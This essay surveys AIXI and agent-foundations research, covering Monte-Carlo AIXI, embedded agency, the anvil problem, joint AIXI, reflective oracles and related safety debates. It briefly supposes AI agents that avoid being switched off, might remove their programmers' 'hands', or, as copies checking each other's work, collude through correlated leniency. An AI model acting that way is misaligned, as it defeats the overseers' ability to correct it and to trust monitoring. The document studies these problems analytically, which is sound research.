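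No external device scores the program on how much diamond exists, so it has to measure the diamond in its own model of the world. It also has to keep recognising carbon when it switches from modelling the world as atoms to modelling it as protons, neutrons and electrons. Nothing in AIXI's hypotheses is labelled "carbon", so the example identifies a gap that a faster computer would not fill. Soares compared the resulting algorithms to probability theory, which helps engineers who have no intention of building a perfect Bayesian reasoner. He did not want to run the algorithms on real machines.

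Soares also explained why he would not rely on testing alone. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio would not have revealed this. However, the example also counts against idealised models, since a theorem about a board without radio would also fail to predict it.

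In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Jacob Cannell asked why researchers could not test safety early, on a population of childlike AIs, and keep the safest designs as the population became more intelligent. Another commenter answered that researchers would need safety properties that still hold when a system gets more resources. Cannell replied that experiments would have to establish this too, by checking for benevolence at each increase in scale, because he did not expect formal analysis to work on systems built from approximations.

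### Ways for the method to go wrong

Yudkowsky accepts that analysis assuming unlimited computing power is risky, because nobody can run the code and mistakes that a test would expose may go unnoticed. He also describes two ways a researcher can produce impressive mathematics and learn nothing from it.

One risk of assuming unlimited computing power is that it can remove the hard part of the problem. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to build a successor that shares its goals. With unlimited power, it could simulate the successor exactly and check. But this requires the AI to be larger than its successor, and the researchers wanted to know how it could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. Yudkowsky treats a paper that was too easy to write as a warning sign. He suggests making whatever is missing a new requirement and trying again. In this case, the new requirement is that the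 AI must judge its successor without predicting every action.

The other is to hide the hard part in an undefined term. Yudkowsky imagines somebody whose theory of chess tells the computer to choose the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", written as a Greek letter, without explaining how to calculate it. A programmer would discover the problem when they reached that part of the program. Yudkowsky thinks researchers can learn to notice it sooner by trying to outline the program on a whiteboard. He gives a similar example for agents like AIXI, which cannot represent damage to themselves. A researcher could add a term for "the effects of actions that change the agent's own hardware", such as dropping an anvil on its head. The formula would then look complete, but nobody could calculate it.

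Together, these warnings weaken the test in the first premise. A researcher who can write the program may still have left out the confusing part of the problem, and the only protection Yudkowsky offers is the researcher's own judgement of what that part was.

### Exploratory engineering

In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard defend research on AIXI-like agents by comparing it with successful theory in other fields. "Exploratory engineering" is Eric Drexler's name for working out what the laws of physics allow before anyone has the tools to build it. In 1959, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that those laws would let people write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007, Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Theorists of spaceflight did similar work before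 the first spacecraft, and Alan Turing described what computers could and could not do several years before engineers built them.

Muehlhauser and Hibbard use finite variants of AIXI because AIXI itself is uncomputable. They state that the safety problems they discuss do not depend on infinite computation. This removes one obstacle to the claim that results about idealised agents transfer to real ones, though not the others.

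Muehlhauser and Hibbard grant that models like AIXI might never lead to useful designs the way the theory of spaceflight did. The closest precedent they give is Butler Lampson's 1973 work on the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking its user's private data. A program can leak data without sending a message, for example by varying how heavily it loads the computer while another program watches. Computer scientists went on to study the problem, and Muehlhauser and Hibbard hope that AIXI-like models will start similar research in AI safety.

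Lampson's work is a good precedent for finding flaws, because he needed only a single leak to show that a system was insecure. Anyone who doubted him could test his claim on existing computers that ran several users' programs at once, and the theorists of spaceflight had well-tested laws of motion. But nobody had an advanced AI on which to check a result about AIXI-like agents, or a tested theory of how such an AI would behave.

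### Karnofsky's test of "tool AI"

AIXI can also be useful to someone who does not consider it a promising design. Holden Karnofsky had proposed building AI as a tool that would work out a good plan and explain it to its users instead of carrying it out. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he used AIXI to examine the idea because of its "unusually high degree of formalization". He suggested having the machine report the action that AIXI's calculation selects and letting people ask what effects that action would have.

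Yudkowsky answered that AIXI's formula cannot provide such a report. Its plans are sequences of outputs, and the programs that make its predictions may represent the world in any way, so it contains no explanation that a programmer could simply print. Listing a plan's effects also requires deciding which ones matter. Suppose that two plans would rescue someone's grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. If the machine has no information that she values the music, its report might omit the loss, but a report of every consequence would never be finished.

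Karnofsky replied that software companies solve such problems all the time. Google Maps works from limited data, and its raw calculations would tell a reader little, but its makers gave it a display that people understand. Yudkowsky countered that a winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, and that explaining one of its recommendations would be much harder. He also denied that everything works like AIXI. He argued that people need to "look a lot harder at an equation" before deciding that it does what they want. The exchange showed that Karnofsky's proposal needed a method of explanation that AIXI's mathematics does not supply, though it did not show that tool AI is impossible.

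### Whether an infinite machine is a simple one

Several objections concern the third step, from unbounded solutions to research on real systems. One LessWrong commenter disputed the assumption that an infinite system is a simple version of a finite one. A defender of MIRI had compared studying AIXI to crawling before walking. The commenter answered that the best AI systems "aren't cut down AIXI systems" but something quite different, so studying AIXI need not lead to them. The defender called the resemblance "the null hypothesis", asked for evidence against it, and thought AIXI would probably yield at least some insights. The commenter replied that research can be a poor choice even if it isn't completely worthless.

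The commenter had the stronger argument. A claim that two systems resemble each other needs support, and researchers with limited time have to compare AIXI with the alternatives.

Another critic accepted that everything is easier with unlimited computing power but said this didn't matter, since nobody has it. This critic expected the first superintelligences to be a patchwork of special techniques, and disputed Turing as a precedent because Babbage had designed general-purpose computers nearly a century before him. A commenter who worked for MIRI replied that researchers can specify what a component has to do without knowing how it does it. They can, for instance, study how to build a safe system out of components that learn well from examples before they settle how the learning works. The forecast of a patchwork has held up only in part. A single kind of neural network now writes, translates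 and programs, though nobody designed those networks by cutting AIXI down.

Another objection is that researchers go to the infinite limit too early. A commenter on Gooen and Shovelain's post took this point from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that many paradoxes arise this way. The commenter wanted to start with an agent that has strictly limited computing power and consider unlimited power only at the end. The earlier button example illustrates the danger, since an agent with an endless lifetime never presses the button.

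Assuming unlimited computing power can also hide problems. Cryptographers have proved encryption schemes secure by treating calculations as abstract operations that take no time. Attackers have then worked out the secret key by measuring how long a real processor takes.

Jessicat, who defended unbounded analysis in that discussion, accepted part of this objection. She wanted to study only algorithms that are limits of bounded ones, so that a powerful enough ordinary computer could approximate them as closely as anyone liked. This restriction excludes some artificial puzzles but not the button problem, because the agent that waits forever is the limit of agents with longer and longer lifetimes.

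### Scarce computation and missing specifications

Cannell suggested that extra computing power might even make the problem harder to think about. A researcher with plenty of it would extend the machine's model of the world far into the future, where the possibilities multiply exponentially, and would have to define good and bad outcomes for all of them. Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power "can always just... not use it".

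Kaj Sotala, another commenter, agreed that unlimited computing power does not make the problem literally harder, but thought that assuming it could direct attention to the wrong questions. In the diamond example, the machine finds the one true theory of physics and then has to find carbon in it. No real machine would have enough computing power to calculate everything from the lowest level up. It would keep several models, some coarse and some detailed, and use the detailed ones only when the extra accuracy justified the extra computation. Its designers would have to make sure that "carbon" in the coarse model corresponds to the right arrangement of particles in the detailed one. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this problem anyway, because no general AI could work without a solution. If so, the problem does not meet Soares's own requirement that others be neglecting it.

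Cannell went further and compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine a few simple principles with many special shortcuts, test the results, and seldom prove anything about them. On this view, assuming unlimited computing power removes most of what there is to understand. Soares answered that the builders of "expert systems" in the 1970s, which used complicated, improvised rules to reason from databases of logical sentences, could also have said that the world was too messy for theory. Then Judea Pearl and others developed the mathematics of probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and made a whole class of improvised solutions obsolete. Cannell replied that these models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing expert systems in most of the others.

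Soares asked Cannell to imagine a programmer from the future who knows how to build a general AI. Soares expected this programmer to be able to explain how the system forms its models of the world. He wondered whether Cannell instead expected the programmer to say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". The developers of today's language models would have to say something close to that. This supports Cannell's view of how people build capable systems, but it does not settle whether they can make such systems safe without better theory. Soares's original worry was that people would build powerful systems they did not understand.

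The critic in the 2015 exchange complained that Friendly AI still lacks a specification, which bears on the second premise. Success in chess or sorting is already defined, so a computer with unlimited power can search for it, but "good for people" has no such definition. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree. Soares chose diamond because it is much easier to define than anything people care about, and he found that even this goal could not be written into a program. They differ from the critic over what to do next. Soares wanted to learn how to give a machine any goal at all about the outside world, whereas the critic wanted to specify the values in detail and to model minds from evidence about real ones.

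### A version of AIXI that runs

Soares's argument does not require AIXI to run on real computers, but building a working version is the most direct way to test whether anyone can scale it down. Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues built one in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). They replaced the mixture of all programs and the search through all possible futures, the two parts of AIXI's formula that require too much computation.

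Their agent uses prediction suffix trees in place of programs. Each tree estimates the probability of the next binary digit in the agent's history by counting which digits have followed the same recent pattern before. If three 1s and one 0 have followed a pattern, the probability of another 1 is (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7. The agent mixes the predictions of all trees up to a maximum depth, giving simpler trees more weight. With a maximum depth of 3, a tree that ignores the past gets a weight of 1/2, and a tree that uses only the last digit gets 1/8. The number of trees grows very quickly with the maximum depth, but an existing method called context tree weighting calculates the exact mixture in time proportional to that depth.

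To plan, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Each sample has four steps:

1. The agent follows a path through futures it has already sampled, and at each point picks the action with the highest score.
2. It adds one new situation to the end of the path.
3. It continues from there with random actions, and uses its learned model to generate the percepts.
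4. It updates the average reward of every action along the path.

An action's score is its average reward so far, rescaled, plus a bonus of *C*√(log *T*/*T*ₐ). Here *T* is the number of times the search has reached that point, *T*ₐ is the number of times it has tried the action there, and *C* sets the weight of the bonus. If *C* is 1 and *T* is 100, an action tried 80 times gets a bonus of 0.24 and an action tried 20 times gets 0.48, so the search keeps returning to actions it has tried less often. With enough samples, the estimates approach the values an exhaustive search would give.

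Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems without telling it the rules. It came close to optimal play on eight of them, and did at least as well as the two rival learning programs wherever they could compare them. Five of the eight give an idea of the difficulty and the cost:

| Task | What the agent has to learn | Actions of experience | Search time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
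| Corridor maze | Where the reward is, when all four cells look the same | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | That the opponent repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Tiger | To listen, with 85 per cent accuracy, before opening one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | The rules, and how to beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker | A three-card game against an opponent with an optimal strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

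The ninth and largest problem was a version of *Pacman* with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, the smell of food, and whatever was in its direct line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. The agent does badly in any environment that a shallow suffix tree cannot predict, and they thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. Unlike AIXI, it also lacks the computing power to work out how much exploring is worthwhile, so they made it act at random some of the time while it learned. In *Pacman*, almost all of its moves were random at first, and more than a third still were after 100,000 moves.

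For *Pacman*, Veness and colleagues also had to limit the agent to planning four moves ahead and basing its predictions on about 96 digits of history, although a single move took up 26. On most of the smaller problems, a cruder planner that built no search tree scored about as well as the full one. The clearest exception was a harder version of Tiger, in which the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. The agent averaged 3.97 points per move there with the full planner, compared with −0.97 with the cruder one. Veness and colleagues suspected that their problems were too modest to need much planning.

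This experiment showed that the theory of AIXI can guide the design of a working program, which had been unclear. But AIXI provided only the plan for combining the parts. The parts came from elsewhere, and one of them, Monte Carlo tree search, had already worked well in programs that play Go. The agent also lacked the features of AIXI on which many safety arguments rely. Its memory and planning horizon were too short for it to form a long-term plan about its operators, so nobody could use it to find out how AIXI would treat them.

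The planning method was more successful in later work. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) applied a similar search to problems whose rules the program could simulate from the start, including another version of *Pacman* with about 10⁵⁶ states. David Silver later led the work on AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

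The suffix trees did not become the usual learning method, even at DeepMind. According to Soares, the AI company's founders counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which develops the theory of AIXI, among four signs that it was time to work on general AI. But when a DeepMind team that included Silver and Veness taught a program to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image in 2015, they used a neural network that estimated the value of each action directly. The network kept no mixture of hypotheses about its environment and did not search ahead.

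## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

The most common criticism of AIXI is that it is separate from its environment. The two interact only through actions and percepts, and critics call the division between them the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who thought mind and body were different substances. Any AI people build will be an embedded agent, a physical part of the world it reasons about. Other things in that world can overheat, copy or damage it, or give it a faster processor. A model that omits such events may mislead researchers about the cases that matter most for safety, such as what an AI would do when people try to switch it off or when it gets a chance to rewrite itself.

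More computing power would not remove the boundary between agent and environment. AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's actions as given, so none of them includes a cause of those actions. The formula also assumes that AIXI will still exist to choose the best action in every later cycle. AIXI is also uncomputable, while its hypotheses are all computable, so none of them can describe a world that contains AIXI. AIXItl has a similar problem because it limits each of its programs to *t* steps, and running all of them takes far longer than that.

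Researchers who work on AIXI's theory saw the difficulty too. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) compare the separation between agent and environment to dualism in the philosophy of mind. They warn that an agent may behave in very risky ways if it doesn't recognise that its environment could alter its memory.

### The anvil problem

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, uses an invented dialogue to argue that a robot controlled by AIXI could not learn to expect death from dropping an anvil on its own computer. After any history, a program that predicts the past and then stops for good needs extra instructions for stopping, and some shorter program predicts the same past and carries on. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, AIXI gives the program that stops about a millionth of the other's weight. Evidence could make up the difference, but AIXI has never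 experienced its own end. Bensinger thinks that watching another AIXI get crushed would not help either, because AIXI has no way to conclude that it is the same sort of thing as the one that was crushed.

One answer is that the model already contains something like death. Some of AIXI's programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1. AIXI researchers have proposed treating the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the chance that it dies. They proved that, for an agent that maximises reward, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. An agent that knows its environment and gets rewards between 0 and 1 will then try to avoid death. But subtracting 2 from every reward makes them all negative, and the same agent will then prefer death, which still gives 0. This proposal gives AIXI a way to represent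 death but no reason to expect it from an anvil in particular, so Bensinger's argument about program length still applies.

Another answer is that every learner has this problem. A commenter on Bensinger's post pointed out that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his own children if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger replied that a child lacks data, whereas AIXI starts with the wrong hypotheses, which more data might never correct. He added that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

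Cole Wyeth later argued that a version of AIXI could arrive at something close to one. Hutter had told him that AIXI would not drop the anvil, because people historically believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. The two eventually found that they were assuming different rules for what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen, such as when an engineer has put electrodes in its circuits. Under the usual rule, AIXI accepts the recorded action and plans from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a game controller from a clumsy friend and learning nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's mistakes. Under the other rule, AIXI ignores the record and recalculates what it would have chosen in every past cycle.

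Suppose AIXI calculates that it chose to raise its left arm, but its camera shows the right arm going up, and this happens whenever an engineer holds a magnet to one of its chips. A simple explanation is a law connecting magnets, chips and failed choices. AIXI can then infer that dropping an anvil on the chips would make its choices fail permanently, even though it can't represent the chips as the source of those choices. Wyeth proved that when some rule corrupts this version of AIXI's actions, the agent does exactly as well as an ordinary AIXI would in an environment with the corruption built in.

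The invented defender in *The Problem with AIXI* had already suggested using magnets, together with punishments for going near danger. Bensinger gave three reasons why punishments would fail:

- They teach AIXI what its programmers think is deadly, so it would ignore dangers that they overlook.
- AIXI might still jump off a cliff to find out whether there is a large reward at the bottom.
- AIXI might notice that punishments come from the programmers' hands, and try getting rid of the hands.

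Wyeth's argument avoids most of this because the magnet serves as evidence about how the world works, not as a punishment. However, engineers still have to tamper gently with AIXI before giving it powerful tools, and AIXI has to be able to see its own actions. The last step is also informal, because the theorem is about AIXI itself, while only an approximation of AIXI could be hit by an anvil.

### When the agent's choices seem to make no difference

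Unlike Bensinger, who worried that AIXI would ignore its hardware, Paul Christiano worried that it would understand its hardware too well. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, he imagines an agent in an indestructible box, connected by an input wire and an output wire to a universe with simple laws. Once the agent has described the universe, it needs another 10,000 bits to define the signals on the two wires.

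The agent can then explain its history with two models. In one, its choices set the signal on the output wire. In the other, the physics of the computer sets the signal, and the agent's choices are a separate input that does nothing. Both models predict the past perfectly, but the first is longer because it also has to specify where the agent's choices enter the physics. Christiano put the difference at around 10,000 bits, which would give the second model 2^10,000 times as much weight. The agent would then plan as though its choices had no effect.

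A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AIXI and Existential Despair* disagreed. Suppose a device copies the agent's output straight back to its input. A program that predicts the input by repeating the output is very short, while a program that ignores the output has to produce the same long sequence some other way. Wyeth gives a similar reply. AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as input, so he thinks that using them will always be simpler than deriving them from physics. His case is strong for AIXI itself, because no computable physics could reproduce its choices exactly. It seems weaker for a computable approximation, because if the description of the universe already includes the computer, it can produce the computer's outputs without making the description longer.

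Wyeth also thinks the despair would be harmless. If 99.9 per cent of the agent's weight is on models in which its choices have no effect, those models add the same amount to the value of every option, so the agent's choice depends only on the other 0.1 per cent. This is correct, but Christiano was worried about which models would make up that 0.1 per cent. A model in which the agent's choices have no effect until it tries something new also fits all the past data, and might need far fewer than 10,000 extra bits. If such models outweighed the ordinary one, the agent's behaviour could become erratic.

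### Code that others can read or change

Soares challenged Hutter's claim that AIXItl is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. He described a game in a small simulated world where a robot called Rob has five turns. Rob carries cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if it can inspect Rob's memory and see, in a simple fixed format, a program certain to drop Rob's cargo on the next turn. Soares wrote a short program that wins the $100. AIXItl can't win, however large it is and however often it plays, because it controls only Rob's output, and the rest of Rob's memory has to hold AIXItl itself.

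In a second game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting a cooperating Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up his processor. Omega doesn't read any code, but it can feel the heat and responds by defecting, which leaves both of them with 1. Rob should therefore cooperate without doing the calculation. AIXItl runs through its enormous list of programs in every cycle, whatever it then chooses, so it always runs hot and gets 1.

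Even if unrealistic, these counterexamples refute Hutter's claim when AIXItl is a physical machine. Soares still called AIXI a useful model, but one that leaves out something he needed to study. Commenters answered that somebody who already knew the rules had written his winning program. One proposed letting AIXItl choose whole programs for the robot to run, with a backup that restores AIXItl afterwards. Soares had anticipated part of this, noting that if AIXItl's output can replace its own code, the theorems about it no longer apply, and nobody can even be sure that its successor will still have a model of its environment.

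Wyeth thinks such situations hardly ever arise. He compares them to a doctor who will only treat patients whose brain scans show a certain pattern, a test most people would also fail. This comparison is less reassuring for AI systems than for people, because whoever runs an AI on their own computers can inspect its code, copy it and test the copies. Wyeth would leave adversaries who read the code to security engineers. That may be the right division of labour, but it means AIXI does not cover the case.

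He concedes that the original model has nothing to offer on self-modification. AIXI already makes the best use of its information, so a better processor would not help it. An anonymous AIXI specialist pointed out that AIXI could still learn to upgrade the rest of its robot, such as the motors, since this only changes the environment. An approximation of AIXI, however, would benefit from more computing power. It could learn from experience what damage does to it, but a commenter doubted that it could predict what it would do if it were ten times smarter. Soares most wanted to understand this case because he worried about an AI that improves itself repeatedly and fails to keep its goals stable.

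### Predicting actions and percepts together

For years, people on both sides argued about these failures without proving much. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff induction to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Its hypotheses are possible worlds that produce the agent's behaviour as well as everything else. Researchers had usually assumed that this approach would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

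If *h* is the history so far, the probability that joint AIXI gives to a percept *e* after an action *a* is

$$P(e\mid h,a)=\sum_i \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h,a)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h,a)}\;\nu_i(e\mid h,a)$$

Here *νᵢ* (nu) is a possible world and *wᵢ* is its starting weight. The fraction is the world's current weight, which depends on *a*, the action the agent is still considering. A world gains weight if it makes that action likely.

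Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which world it is in, and this changes what it does. Suppose it can take action A or B, and gives two worlds equal weight. In the lucky world, it takes A with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the unlucky world, it takes A with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. When joint AIXI considers A, the lucky world's weight rises to 0.9, so A has an expected reward of 0.9 and B has 0.1. It takes A, although its choice has no effect on the reward. Ordinary AIXI doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, so it would value both at 0.5. Philosophers call joint AIXI's approach evidential decision theory. They contrast it with causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about.

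Wyeth and Hutter then considered joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. By adapting an earlier theorem about prediction, they showed that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. In infinitely many cycles, it gives the correct digit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, then after 50 such cycles the probability it has given to the whole series of rewards is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, and it keeps falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI can't fail this way because it gives the copying environment a fixed weight at the start, and the probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards never falls below that weight.

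Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial solution. Like AIXI's, joint AIXI's probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1. They considered a version that rescales these probabilities in every cycle so that they add up to exactly 1. This version eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction goes on forever.

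Together, the two results show that in the copying environment the original version keeps reserving some probability for the sequence ending. If it had come to expect the wrong digit instead, rescaling would not fix the problem. Suppose, for example, that the original version gives 0.6 to the correct digit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to no further digit. Rescaling then raises the probability of the correct digit to 0.6/0.601, or 0.998. If the missing probability stands for death, joint AIXI keeps expecting to die in an environment that can't kill it, which is the opposite of the critics' complaint that AIXI could not expect death at all.

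The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, because Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about which actions joint AIXI would take. A standard guarantee for Solomonoff induction requires that the sequence come from one of the predictor's hypotheses. Joint AIXI chooses its actions by maximising reward over an uncomputable mixture, so its own behaviour need not match any of those hypotheses.

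But joint AIXI may never choose the harmful sequences. No program can print them, because Solomonoff induction would eventually learn any sequence that a program can print. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 every time. A very short program can print that sequence, so an agent that followed this policy would learn the rule. Nobody has proved that joint AIXI would follow it, or that joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments generally. Wyeth and Hutter had set out to prove that joint AIXI fails, but they found a failure that might never occur and a success in a limited class of environments. They don't know whether the rescaled version can learn environments that involve chance.

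### Repairs

Joint AIXI's learning problem is not realizable, meaning that the true world isn't among its hypotheses. Three researchers at MIRI, including Soares, had removed this difficulty in 2015 with a reflective oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it, such as whether a given machine will output 1 with a probability greater than one half.

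Such questions could produce a paradox. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether the machine will output 1 with a probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so either answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The machine then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the borderline case where the oracle may give either answer.

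If AIXI's hypotheses include every machine with access to a reflective oracle, AIXI can itself be such a machine, so a world that contains AIXI is one of its hypotheses. The same approach works for several agents that learn about each other. Game theorists say that players have a "grain of truth" if their beliefs give some weight to how the others really behave. Two ordinary AIXIs lack this grain of truth because each is too complex to be among the other's hypotheses. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve this problem for a very large class of agents.

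They also showed that a computer can approach one reflective oracle in the limit, by revising its answers until they settle. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI may be underappreciated, because this result gives it a better claim to being approximable than AIXI has. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and they don't know how it would treat repeated self-improvement. There are also many reflective oracles, which may answer borderline questions differently, and the theory gives no way to choose between them.

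Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and others published in 2023, plans less than ordinary AIXI. Ordinary AIXI assumes that it will act perfectly in every later cycle. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own future behaviour and learns to predict it, as it does with the environment. It then chooses only its next action, the one with the highest expected reward given what it will probably do afterwards. The proof that this works assumes that an optimal policy is among the policies it considers, which again requires something like a reflective oracle. Self-AIXI also starts by treating its own policy and its environment as independent, so it can't assume from the outset that other agents resemble it.

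*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops that last assumption. Each of its agents has hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself. Universes in which agents resemble each other get more weight because they have shorter descriptions. If each agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice.

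The main consequence is for cooperation. Suppose two copies of an AI each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed does better by defecting, whatever that choice is. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's, and thinks the two will match with probability *q*, expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5(1 − *q*) + *q* from defecting, so it cooperates whenever *q* is above 5/7.

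Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, if they have a grain of truth, come close to a stable pattern in which each acts as well as possible given its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be mistaken, so the theorem does not guarantee cooperation. Cooperation can also be unwelcome. For example, a company that uses one copy of a model to check another's work might prefer that neither copy treated its own leniency as evidence that the other would be lenient. This problem cannot arise in the earlier models, which place a single agent outside its environment. However, the universal version of the framework relies on reflective oracles, so it does not describe agents with limited computation.

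### Starting from something other than AIXI

Other researchers thought that repairing AIXI was the wrong approach. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant begin *Embedded Agency* (2019) with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He affects the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. He can hold the whole game in his mind, so although he may be unsure which game he is playing, he always knows how a given game would respond to his inputs. AIXI is in the same position, but a real agent is smaller than the world it has to understand and is made of the same materials.

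Demski and Garrabrant divide the difficulty into four problems: how an agent that is part of its world should make decisions, how it can model a world larger than itself, how it can trust a more capable successor, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it. AIXI's formula assumes away the first two, and the other two don't arise because AIXI never changes and has no parts. This is a good argument for studying the problems separately, but Demski and Garrabrant only set them out and didn't propose a formula to replace Hutter's.

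Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others developed in 2016, gives a formal answer to part of the second problem. AIXI works out every consequence of its hypotheses instantly, but a real reasoner may know the rules of arithmetic and still be unsure whether a large number is prime. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Unlike Solomonoff induction, the method is computable, though far too slow to use. It does not choose actions, so it can replace only the part of AIXI that forms beliefs.

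Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian work starts from the fact that an embedded agent cannot have a complete and correct hypothesis about its world. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis gives a definite probability to everything that might happen. Kosoy allows hypotheses that specify some things and leave others open, and her agents choose the policy with the best worst case. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. In the worst case the bet's expected payoff is 4, so the agent prefers a certain 4.5. This approach suits the copying environment that caused problems for joint AIXI, because "each reward repeats the action before it" is a useful hypothesis even if the agent can't predict its own actions. The drawback is that an agent that plans for the worst may turn down good gambles. Wyeth, who wants the field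 to build on AIXI, admits that he does not understand infra-Bayesianism, so his preference for AIXI's methods isn't based on a detailed comparison.

### Guidance or distraction

AIXI did contain the kind of mistaken preconception that the respondent in the 2015 exchange had warned about, but critics could identify it because Hutter had defined AIXI exactly. Soares could point to the register that AIXItl doesn't control. Bensinger could explain in terms of program length why AIXI would not expect to die, and Wyeth could answer him with a theorem. The first repair came from MIRI, where some of AIXI's strongest critics worked.

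Wyeth complains that researchers abandoned AIXI at the first sign of philosophical trouble and built separate theories that share few tools. Wyeth and Hutter's paper supports him to some extent. The simplest embedded version of AIXI went largely unexamined for years while people assumed that it failed, and it turned out to fail less clearly than they had assumed. It would therefore be hard to argue that AIXI's failures took up most of the field's attention.

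Theorists have made good progress on agents that predict themselves and each other, but much less on agents that upgrade themselves or reason with limited computing power, the areas where the critics thought safety was most at stake. Wyeth would like someone to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, because he wants to delay self-improving AI and such a proof might show which kinds of training to avoid.

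He also thinks this criticism may matter less in practice than in philosophy. The usual way of training language models doesn't specifically address embeddedness, yet many people expect those models to become generally intelligent. If engineers can get around the problem without solving it, a crude approximation of AIXI might get around it too. That would strengthen the case for AIXI as a design, but weaken one of the main reasons for studying its failures, namely that builders of safe AI would first need a theory of embedded agents.

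## How much depends on the choice of prior

Many people who reject AIXI as a model of an embedded agent still accept that it would be the best possible agent in a world that did not affect its hardware. Hutter proved that AIXI is optimal in several senses, and his view of it still has influential supporters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of machine intelligence and calls it "theoretically well understood".

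AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises expected reward, calculated from its own prior. An agent with absurd beliefs can be optimal in this sense and still do badly. So the optimality proofs don't show that AIXI is intelligent unless its prior is sensible, and that prior depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Simple in which language?

Suppose a predictor has seen ten zeros and has to predict the next digit. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, compares two Python programs that fit the data: a two-line program that prints zeros forever, and a six-line program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. A prior based on Python therefore favours another zero. But a different language could have a single built-in command for "ten zeros, then ones", and a prior based on that language would favour a one. Neth calls such reference machines "gruesome", and points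 out that nothing in Solomonoff's method gives a reason to prefer a natural one.

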